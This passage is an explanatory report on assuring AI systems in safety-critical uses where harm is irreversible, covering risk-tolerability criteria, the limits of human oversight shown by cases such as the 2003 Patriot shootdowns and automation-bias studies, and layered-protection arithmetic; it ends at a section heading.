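# Assurance of AI where errors cannot be undone and human oversight is not enough

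## What assurance, human oversight and irreversible harm mean

Assuring an AI system means establishing, and showing others, that it will behave acceptably in a particular use. Engineers have done comparable work for decades on aircraft, nuclear reactors and chemical plants. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls these safety-critical systems, the usual term for systems whose failure could cause loss of life, significant damage to property or damage to the environment. AI now performs or advises on functions of this kind in weapons, hospitals and power networks. In some uses, no person can reliably check the AI's decisions, even though such checks are commonly offered as reassurance, and nobody can undo an error afterwards. Regulators, armed forces and manufacturers then have to decide what evidence, if any, would justify letting the system act.

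### Assurance, testing, certification and regulation

Assurance means justified confidence, backed by evidence that others can inspect, that a system will behave acceptably in a stated use. Evidence that justifies confidence in a dosing program on adult wards does not justify confidence in its use for newborns. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) instead uses the word for the process of measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is. People gain justified confidence through that process.

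*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) breaks justified confidence into a claim, some evidence, and an argument that connects them. Suppose a hospital claims that its software finds 99% of strokes on its own brain scans. The evidence is a trial on 5,000 past scans. The argument is that next year's scans will resemble those 5,000 because they will come from the same scanners and the same mix of patients. If the hospital buys a new scanner, the trial results are still true, but the argument no longer holds. Richard and colleagues consider the argument the weakest of the three parts for AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps and use software tools. A developer can complete every required test and still have no good reason to expect the same behaviour in the field.

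Testing is only part of assurance. In Richard and colleagues' scheme, testers generate data under stated conditions, evaluators judge the data against stated criteria, and a separate authority weighs that judgment alongside need, cost and schedule before putting the system into service. Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because the test aircraft did not crash.

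Certification is narrower still. A certificate is a formal statement by a recognised body that a product meets a particular set of requirements, so it is only as useful as those requirements. A product can fully meet a standard and still kill someone through a hazard the standard omits. Regulation consists of legally binding rules set by a public authority and enforced by an inspector or court. A regulator may demand assurance or accept a certificate as part of it, and may also forbid a use however good the evidence looks.

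The documents in this field differ in how binding they are, and people often confuse them. Laws must be followed. A standard is an agreed way of doing things, published by a body such as the International Organization for Standardization. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. The same bodies publish technical reports, which give information but contain no requirements, so there is nothing in them to comply with. Guidance is a regulator's explanation of how to satisfy the law, and it usually allows other ways of doing so.

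US law requires that any catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems be "extremely improbable". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, defines this without a number in *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024), as a failure that nobody anticipates during the total operational life of all airplanes of the type. The well-known figure of one in a billion flight hours appears in an FAA advisory circular, *AC 25.1309-1B*, which is guidance. Under the circular, meeting that figure provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance.

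Standards make evidence easier for an outsider to compare and check, but an outsider can inspect a good argument without them. The UK government's claim that "without standards we have advice, not assurance" is therefore too strong. Feakins and colleagues point out that the safety case (a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment) developed under regulators who set goals and left the method to the operator.

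### Irreversible harm and time to harm

Irreversible harm is harm that no later action can undo without unacceptable sacrifice. Time to harm is the interval between a dangerous error and the last point at which someone can prevent the harm. The two ideas are connected because there is usually a period after an error when someone can still correct it.

A prescribing program might propose ten times the correct dose of a blood thinner. If a pharmacist reads the order in the afternoon and the nurse gives the drug in the evening, the time to harm is several hours, and a phone call is enough to correct the error. If the program is connected directly to an infusion pump, the drug reaches the vein at once. An antidote may add a few minutes, but if the dose is fatal, the harm cannot be undone.

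If an air-defence system labels an airliner as a missile, an operator can cancel the false alarm. Once an interceptor has been fired at the airliner, the error may already be irreversible. Some interceptors accept a self-destruct command in flight, but this gives the operator only seconds more to act.

If a protective device in a power network trips a circuit breaker without cause, a district loses power, but an engineer can restore it by closing the breaker. If a control error burns out a large transformer, manufacturers must build the replacement to order, which may take a year or more. This harm counts as irreversible even though the transformer can be replaced, because the definition includes the words "at any acceptable cost" and a town cannot wait that long for electricity.

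Irreversibility is different from severity. A citywide blackout can cost millions and still be reversible, except for the harm to anyone whose home ventilator stopped, while a small surgical scar is permanent but hardly matters. Official scales tend to grade severity alone. In the FAA's classification, a failure that kills one passenger can fall in the "hazardous" class, while one that kills two or more people is "catastrophic" and is permitted only a hundredth as often, although one death is as irreversible as several. Such a scale helps in deciding how much effort to put into prevention, but not in judging whether anyone could step in after the error.

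Inaction can also cause irreversible harm, as when an air-defence system fails to fire at a real missile, a hospital alarm stays silent while an infection spreads through the blood, or a reactor protection system fails to shut the reactor down. "When in doubt, do nothing" is therefore a sound rule only for a system with a safe state, a condition in which it causes no harm. A chemical plant can usually shut down, but an aircraft at 10,000 metres or a ventilator with a patient attached cannot simply stop.

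The same goes for the decision not to use a technology at all. The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives the example of electricity in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, its 2001 account of how it makes decisions. HSE puts each person's risk of death from electricity at about one in a million a year, and notes that electricity saves many more lives through light, heat and life-support machines. So a fair assessment of an AI system has to count deaths from wrong action, deaths from wrong inaction, and deaths that would occur without the system. Those who propose a system tend to stress the deaths that would occur without it and leave the other two figures vague, while its opponents do the reverse.

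### In, on and out of the loop

A human is in the loop when the system cannot act until a person approves the action. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. A human is out of the loop when the system acts and nobody can intervene before the harm occurs. For example, an infusion pump can wait for a nurse to confirm each change of dose, change the dose while a nurse watches a screen, or run overnight while the patient sleeps and nobody watches the screen.

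These labels describe how oversight is arranged but leave open whether it works. A nurse who confirms every change within a second, without reading it, is in the loop but prevents nothing. Richard and colleagues therefore argue against treating oversight as something an organisation either has or lacks. They say a supervisor needs a usable picture of what the system is doing and will do next, the authority to intervene, and enough time to do so before the consequences arrive. In the opinion piece *Accountability Is A Design Property*, Cockburn (2026), a manager at an engineering company, proposes a practical test of whether the person could have changed the outcome competently, reliably and authoritatively. If not, Cockburn argues, the person bears the liability by default without having real control.

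Four conditions put a decision beyond human oversight.

Human oversight may fail because a decision is too fast, so that harm occurs before a person can notice the error, understand it and act. There may also be too many decisions to check. An operator who needs thirty seconds for each alert can handle forty an hour, but two hundred would take a hundred minutes. A decision may be too hard to judge because the person has no independent way to tell a good answer from a bad one. Richard and colleagues imagine a naval system that maintains a picture of the surrounding sea and hands it from one watch to the next. The system mixes its own inferences with actual observations, and the relieving officer cannot tell which is which. The system may also be out of contact because it is under water, behind a jammed radio link, or too far away for a signal to arrive in time.

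All of these are matters of degree, and they shift from hour to hour. The forty alerts take twenty minutes of work, which is manageable over an hour but overwhelms the operator if they all arrive within five minutes. Richard and colleagues describe the same effect in a system that reassigns military units as their status changes. How much each officer must monitor depends on the system's rate of output rather than the number of staff, so officers have the least time to intervene when the fighting is most intense. A designer can also make oversight easier, for instance by slowing the system down, grouping alerts or adding an independent sensor. Judging whether a human can oversee a system therefore requires knowing how many decisions there are, how quickly they come and what the person can see.

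### How much risk is tolerable

No amount of evidence brings a risk to zero, so somebody has to decide how much is tolerable. In Britain, the term "tolerable" goes back to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. According to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Sir Frank Layfield's 1986 inquiry report recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk to workers and the public.

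HSE divides risk into three regions. At the top, a risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits, save in exceptional circumstances. At the bottom, it is broadly acceptable and the regulator would not usually ask for more. In between, people tolerate the risk for the sake of the benefit, provided that the operator keeps it as low as reasonably practicable. For risks of death HSE puts approximate numbers on the boundaries:

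- 1 in 1,000 a year is the most that is just tolerable for a worker.
- 1 in 10,000 a year is the limit for a member of the public who has the risk imposed on them in the wider interest of society.
- 1 in 1,000,000 a year marks the top of the broadly acceptable region, for both.
- An accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people at once is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year.

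HSE calls these criteria "merely guidelines" and adds that the upper limits are rarely a constraint. In 1999/2000 the death rate in British construction was 1 in 21,438, far below the limit for workers. HSE also accepts that what is tolerable may differ between peace and war, which matters for military systems.

A separate, binding duty comes from the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which obliges employers to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable. In practice, this means adopting a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a circular for inspectors of major chemical sites, since withdrawn, valued the avoidance of one statistical death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentioned a suggested upper value of ten for the ratio of cost to benefit. On those figures, a device expected to prevent 0.1 deaths has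 a benefit of £165,000, and an operator whose risk is close to the unacceptable region might have to spend up to £1.65 million on it. The circular acknowledged that it was still unclear how the ratio should rise with the risk.

The aviation figure has a more improvised history than its fame suggests. According to the FAA, British regulators certifying Concorde in the 1960s took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that failures of aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, which gave one in ten million. They then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred distinct ways for its systems to fail catastrophically, and shared the allowance equally among them:

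$$10^{-6} \times \tfrac{1}{10} \times \tfrac{1}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour}$$

So the limit applies to each type of catastrophic failure, not to the aircraft as a whole. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, accumulates 90 million hours. If one type of catastrophic failure occurs at the maximum allowed rate, the chance that the fleet ever experiences it is about 9%. The FAA also forbids any single failure from being catastrophic, however unlikely it is. It treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. According to the FAA, the numbers remain in use because the safety that airliners have achieved in service is still acceptable.

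A third set of figures applies to individual safety functions, such as a valve that opens when the pressure climbs too high. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), which set how rarely such a function may fail. For low-demand functions, the levels limit the probability that the function fails when called upon. Low demand means that the function has to act no more than once a year, according to a customer manual from the instrument maker Pepperl+Fuchs. For functions in frequent or continuous use, the levels limit dangerous failures per hour.

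| SIL | Low demand: average probability of failure when needed | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose a vessel would burst once in ten years without protection, and the operator can tolerate one burst in 50,000 years. The relief function must cut the frequency by a factor of 5,000, so it may fail at most twice in 10,000 demands, which falls within SIL 3. The hourly figures look far stricter than the per-demand figures mainly because a year has 8,760 hours. The weakest permitted SIL 1 function in continuous use fails dangerously about once in eleven years.

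These numbers are not directly comparable, though people sometimes compare them. HSE's limits apply to one person's risk over a year, the aviation figure applies to one type of failure over an hour of flight, and a SIL is a grade for one protective function.

### Why learned systems strain the older methods

Failure rates of this sort suit parts that wear out or break. Design mistakes are present from the start and cause failures only in situations that expose them, so for these the FAA relies on what it calls development assurance. This is planned, systematic work that shows, with adequate confidence, that engineers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. Engineers can do this only if they have requirements to check against, and that condition is the first to fail with machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from examples.

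Testers can sort inputs into classes and let one member stand for the rest only if they have a complete specification. If the rule is "open the valve when the pressure exceeds 80 bar", a tester can try 79, 80 and 81, and has good reason to think that 95 will behave like 81. "Stop for pedestrians" can't be tested this way because nobody can write down which patterns of pixels make a pedestrian, which is why engineers resort to learning. Richard and colleagues give a military example in which an AI agent proposes to move a maintenance unit between two support areas, and also to move the unit that screens the main attack one hour before the attack begins. On paper both are reassignments of a unit, so a standard method would put them in one class and test only one of them, even though the second would leave the main force exposed.

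The behaviour of a learned system also comes from its data. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs fit the examples. If the examples include few pedestrians in wheelchairs, the system may fail to recognise such pedestrians. An inspector could read the code that runs the network without finding this fault, because it comes from the training examples.

Retraining an AI system to fix one error can change its other answers, including ones that testers have already approved. According to *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), traditional assurance arguments assume a fairly stable product, a fairly stable body of evidence and changes that people manage, and autonomous AI systems challenge all three assumptions. Some systems can change even without an update. An agent that keeps a memory of earlier work may behave differently in June than it did in its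 March tests, while its version number stays the same and nothing prompts anyone to test it again. Richard and colleagues, who describe this problem, acknowledge that they mostly inferred the strain on testing methods from the nature of the systems and ran no experiments to measure it. How quickly the evidence becomes outdated in practice remains an open question.

One response is to make narrower claims. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with AI that controls physical machines, recommends that a claim identify the exact system and model versions, the tasks, the operating conditions and the acceptable level of risk. The claim should also list the changes that should trigger a restriction or a new assessment. The hospital's claim about its stroke software would cover one version of the program on one model of scanner, and would lapse when either changed.

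## When a human overseer can and cannot prevent the harm

Evidence that covers one version of a program on one model of scanner leaves a great deal uncovered, and organisations commonly fill the gap with a person who checks what the system does. The argument for relying on that person has five premises:

- The person has time to notice an error, understand it and stop it before the harm.
- The person has information that the machine lacks or misreads.
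- The person judges better than the machine in the cases that matter.
- The person stays attentive, even when errors are rare.
- The person has real authority to stop the machine.

All five conditions have to hold for the same decision. If each held 90% of the time, independently, all five would hold only 59% of the time. In practice they tend to fail together, since a hurried person also looks at less information and defers to the AI more readily.

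### Time and information: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003, a battery destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading for the battery. The battery's crew queried the aircraft's identification transponder and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the inquiry summary that the UK Ministry of Defence published in 2004.

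The crew also had little information. Much of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. Almost everything they knew about the object came from the computer they were supposed to check. According to the inquiry, their instructors had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had concentrated on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. The crew had the authority to hold fire, and if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But a crew that waits when the missile is real may die, so holding fire when unsure was not a safe rule either.

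On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger, describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had told crews to keep their launchers on standby, which added a human step before any launch. When a false ballistic missile track appeared on the screen, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them and not knowing that this would cause a launch. The system was in automatic-fire mode, and it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

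The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, pointed out in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in a theatre with some 60 Patriot units. The system therefore had millions of chances to make a mistake with friendly aircraft, and even a very low error rate could kill a few people. The batteries had also engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, so switching them off would have been risky too.

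### Does the person judge better than the machine?

Even with plenty of time, a human check helps only if the person is right where the machine is wrong. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They reported differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores, corrected for small samples. On average, the combinations scored 0.64 higher than people alone but 0.23 lower than the better of people or AI alone.

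The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI did, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision, as is usual in human oversight.

One of the pooled studies, for example, used the same interface and an AI with the same 73% accuracy for different tasks. People detecting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. People classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust advice about it.

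The same team has since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to search the literature and extract results from 420 papers. People with AI again did 0.53 better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experimenters had tested the AI by itself. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the team warns that this correlation could reflect other features of those experiments.

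*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those who had a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

These averages weaken the premise about judgement but do not refute it. A reviewer who wrongly overrules twenty harmless outputs but stops a fatal one saves a life while lowering average accuracy. For irreversible harm, the relevant measure is how well reviewers catch dangerous errors, and experimenters can only study that by deliberately inserting such errors into the outputs being reviewed.

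### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions, even when other evidence contradicts them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the ratings came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

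| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The gap probably arose both because good suggestions led some readers to the right answer and because bad ones led others to a wrong one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, adds that the AI was simulated, so the figures measure how readers responded to supposed AI advice, not to a product in use.

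A team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham separated the two effects by having ten readers go through the same 60 cases twice, first alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The readers' median detection rate for cancers that the AI had missed fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer and shorter fixations on those cases. On cases where the AI had raised a false alarm, the readers made fewer mistakes with the tool than without it. They could examine a prompt and dismiss it, but nothing drew their attention to a place that the AI had left unmarked. This is a problem for any arrangement in which a person reviews only what the AI flags.

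Training in the weaknesses of AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 that recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included the critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Consulting them was optional, and about 70% of the physicians did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

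The group with flawed advice scored 73.3% and the other group 84.9%, an adjusted difference of 14 points averaged over all six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the difference on the altered cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it measured the effect of bad advice only against good advice, and we don't know whether the doctors would have done better with no advice.

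Overseers may not learn from experience that a system is unreliable. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* with an invented disease. In one experiment, 118 doctors each treated 60 fictitious patients whom an AI had labelled as highly or slightly sensitive to a drug. After each decision, the doctors saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless and the drug had no effect, since 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors should have rated the drug's effectiveness at 0 out of 100, but they rated it at 68 for the supposedly sensitive patients and 47 for the others.

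The doctors had partly created the misleading evidence by giving the drug to 78% of the first group and only 37% of the second. A doctor who treats nearly everyone sees many recoveries after treatment and few untreated patients to compare them with. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to a classification may be sensible when a doctor knows nothing about the disease. But these doctors could see the recovery figures and still misjudged the drug.

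The same problems arise when advice comes from a person. *Do as AI say* (2021) gave physicians diagnostic advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and they often failed to dismiss wrong advice under either label. The difficulty lies in checking a confident answer that someone else has already produced, which overseers have to do routinely.

### Loss of skill

An overseer also has to remain able to do the work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced AI for finding polyps in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards.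 With the AI switched on, the rate was 25.3%, no improvement on the rate before its introduction.

This was a comparison over time, not an experiment, and the centres became busier during the study. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 in the first three months to 1,382 in the second three. Doctors may have found less because they were busier. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per procedure stayed the same.

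By contrast, the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) reports that Okumura and colleagues followed more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies over three years and found no decline in unaided performance. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. However, the team included developers of the AI system and studied only one centre, so it is still unclear whether a few months of AI assistance erodes skill. A hospital that relies on its doctors as a fallback can check for this by switching the AI off at intervals and comparing results, as the Polish centres did.

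### Authority and blame

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Such policies typically let an agency use a risky algorithm on condition that an official supervises it. Green argues that officials mostly cannot provide this supervision, for reasons like those above, so requiring it makes the algorithm look acceptable without making it safe. He writes that the policies "legitimize government uses of faulty and controversial algorithms" (quoted in Kandikatla and Radeljić, *AI and Human Oversight*, 2025).

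Green also argues that human oversight shifts the blame for an algorithm's errors onto the official who approved its output, while those who built and bought the algorithm can point to the oversight as a safeguard they provided. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in the official's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. Cockburn likewise objects to using a human in the loop to "launder accountability".

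Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm and show empirical evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public would review that justification before the agency could go ahead. On this view, a legal demand for oversight, such as Article 14 of the EU AI Act, or a policy calling for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, provides assurance only to the extent that evidence shows people can meet it.

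How much harm an ineffective oversight rule does depends on what would happen without it. If the agency would otherwise have dropped the algorithm, the rule has allowed a dangerous system into use. If the agency would have run it unsupervised, even a poor reviewer stops some errors and gives those affected someone to appeal to. Green's cases come mainly from government decisions about people, in areas such as criminal justice and welfare, where people may not learn for years, if ever, that a decision was wrong. A hospital can plant errors and count how many a pharmacist catches, so Green's demand for evidence is easier to satisfy in medicine than in the government decisions that prompted it.

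### When the overseer does prevent the harm

On 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites signalled the launch of an American nuclear missile, followed by four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He was right, as the satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket exhaust. Petrov later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five, that he distrusted the satellite system, which was new, and that ground radar showed no missiles. He also said that he had been far from certain.

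Petrov had several minutes, a second source of information, an engineer's knowledge of the system's weaknesses and the authority to call the alarm false. The Patriot crew had only the authority. Petrov's success is a single case, and it is famous because it ended well, so nobody can estimate from it how often overseers succeed. It does show that a person can catch an error the designers had not foreseen.

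In an opinion piece, *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?*, Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues that in high-stakes settings late human intervention is too slow and inconsistent, and that any cue regular enough to guide people can be built into the model beforehand. Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles used such a cue, and a programmer could have written it as a rule, but somebody would have had to think of it in advance. The case for a human overseer is strongest for errors that nobody anticipated, which are also the errors nobody can collect much data on.

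People are sometimes good at catching errors that experimenters can anticipate. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin as the patient. Each doctor chose doses of two treatments for six patients with sepsis. After each choice, the doctor saw an AI's recommended doses and said whether they would stop them if a machine were about to give them automatically. Two of the six recommendations were dangerous. Doctors said they would stop 83% of these, or 92% if requests for a senior colleague's opinion count as stops.

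The conditions for catching errors were about as favourable as they could be. There was no time pressure, the dangerous doses were extreme, and the doctors knew that nobody had yet evaluated the AI prospectively. They had also already chosen a dose of their own to compare with the AI's. This probably helped, but we cannot tell from the experiment by how much, because every group did it. The doctors' caution also led them to stop 29% of the safe recommendations. When a researcher playing the bedside nurse urged doctors to change their minds, two junior doctors let through a dangerous dose that they had been about to stop.

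MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial with 105,934 women, tested radiologists working with AI in real mammography screening. In the standard arm, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other arm, an AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI found 29% more cancers and cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

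*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The main measure was interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening and before the next one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI arm and 1.76 in the standard arm. The 12% reduction in AusDoc's headline could be due to chance, because the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and the false-alarm rate was the same in both arms.

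These results are compatible with the experiments on automation bias. Suppose an AI marks 85 of 100 cancers and misses 15. On the Nottingham figures, readers would find about 11 of those 15 without the AI but only 6 with it, a loss of 5. If the AI's marks help them find an extra 10% of the other 85, they gain 8 or 9, so the programme finds more cancers overall. MASAI is therefore evidence that radiologists and AI can share the work well. It does not show that radiologists catch the AI's mistakes, because no arm tested the AI alone.

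Designers can also make checking easier. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light showing three other language models' confidence in each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, but because it received both aids together, it is unclear which one helped. The traffic light could also mislead physicians if the other models made the same mistake as ChatGPT-5.1.

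### A reviewer with a 90% catch rate

Suppose a program makes a million changes a year to the settings of a hospital's infusion pumps, and 100 of them are dangerous. An alarm flags every dangerous change and 1% of the safe ones. A pharmacist must approve or cancel each flagged change before it takes effect. The pharmacist would have to review 10,099 flagged changes a year, or about 28 a day, of which roughly one in a hundred would be dangerous.

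If the pharmacist catches 90% of the dangerous changes, 10 a year still reach patients. If the pharmacist also wrongly cancels the change in 5% of false alarms, about 500 patients a year miss a change they needed, and about 85% of all cancellations are mistakes.

The pharmacist is unlikely to keep catching 90% of the dangerous changes. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that volunteers searching for tools in cluttered artificial images missed 7% of them when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The volunteers were not pharmacists, but dangerous changes are just as rare for this pharmacist, at one in a hundred. If the pharmacist also missed 30%, 30 dangerous changes a year would reach patients instead of 10.

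Now suppose engineers improve the program until it makes only 10 dangerous changes a year. Without a reviewer, all 10 reach patients, the same number as with the old program and a pharmacist who never tires. If the pharmacist stays, they see a real error about once every five weeks, among some 1,000 false alarms. Even if they catch 90% of the errors, they prevent 9 dangerous changes a year and still wrongly cancel 500 safe ones. If one in 55 of those cancellations did equally serious harm, the review would do as much damage as it prevented. As a program improves, the case for having someone approve each of its actions gets weaker, unless the alarms improve too.

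Fewer alarms would help, within limits. Suppose that, with the original program, the hospital raises the alarm's threshold so that it flags only 0.1% of safe changes but misses 5 of the 100 dangerous ones. About one alarm in eleven is now real. If that brings the pharmacist back to a 90% catch rate, 9 or 10 of the flagged errors get through, along with the 5 the alarm missed, for a total of about 15 a year. That is half as many as with a pharmacist worn down by false alarms.

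The hospital can also plant errors, as airports do when software adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. The software would block the planted errors before they reached a pump. With 200 planted errors a year under the original settings, one alarm in 34 would call for a cancellation, instead of one in a hundred. The hospital can also use the planted errors to measure the pharmacist's catch rate, which anyone needs to know before counting the pharmacist as a layer of protection. If the pharmacist catches 180 of the 200, the true rate is probably between 85% and 94%, though this range applies only to the kinds of error that were planted.

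## How much protection layers of monitoring give

A pharmacist who catches 90% of dangerous doses misses one in ten, so a hospital may add a second check and a third. Engineers call this defence in depth, where an error causes harm only if every safeguard fails. Layered monitoring applies the idea to checks on what a system does. Three checks that each miss one error in ten would together miss only one in a thousand, provided that nothing makes them miss the same errors, which is the hardest part to ensure.

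### Layer of protection analysis

Oil, gas and chemical companies have a standard way of doing this arithmetic, called layer of protection analysis (LOPA). The Center for Chemical Process Safety, part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), developed it in the 1990s with Dow and other companies. Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, works through an example for HSE based on the Buncefield fuel depot in England, where an overfilled petrol tank caused a huge explosion in December 2005. The analysis has five steps:

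1. The analyst chooses one accident and decides how rare it must be. Chambers takes an explosion that could harm people outside the depot, and sets the target at once in 10 million years.
2. The analyst lists the events that could start the accident and estimates how often each occurs. Chambers lists five, including a stuck level gauge and a crew that opens the valves to the wrong tank. A crew that picks the wrong tank once in 200 fills, and does 50 fills a year, makes this mistake every four years.
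3. The analyst multiplies each frequency by the probability of the circumstances the accident needs. Here these are calm weather (0.03) and an ignition that comes only after the vapour cloud has grown large (0.8).
4. The analyst multiplies again by the probability that each protection layer fails. The tank has three layers: a control-room operator who responds to a high-level alarm, a second operator who checks the level separately, and an automatic trip that stops the flow. Each fails one time in ten.
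5. The analyst adds up the results and compares the total with the target. If the total is too high, the site needs another layer or a better one.

For the wrong tank, the calculation is:

$$0.25 \times 0.8 \times 0.03 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 6 \times 10^{-6} \text{ explosions per year}$$

The stuck gauge needs different treatment because the high-level alarm takes its reading from that gauge and stays silent if the gauge sticks. Chambers therefore gives the alarm a failure probability of 1 in that row, meaning it adds no protection.

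The five events together would cause an explosion about once in 46,000 years, roughly 220 times too often. The site therefore needs a further safety function that fails at most once in 220 demands, which is SIL 2. An analyst who looked only at the worst single event would have asked for one in 60, which is SIL 1. Chambers considers the input figures typical of the studies that companies send to HSE, but HSE doesn't endorse them for use elsewhere. The second step becomes much harder with an AI system in control, because the list has to include kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet.

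### What counts as a layer, and how much an operator counts for

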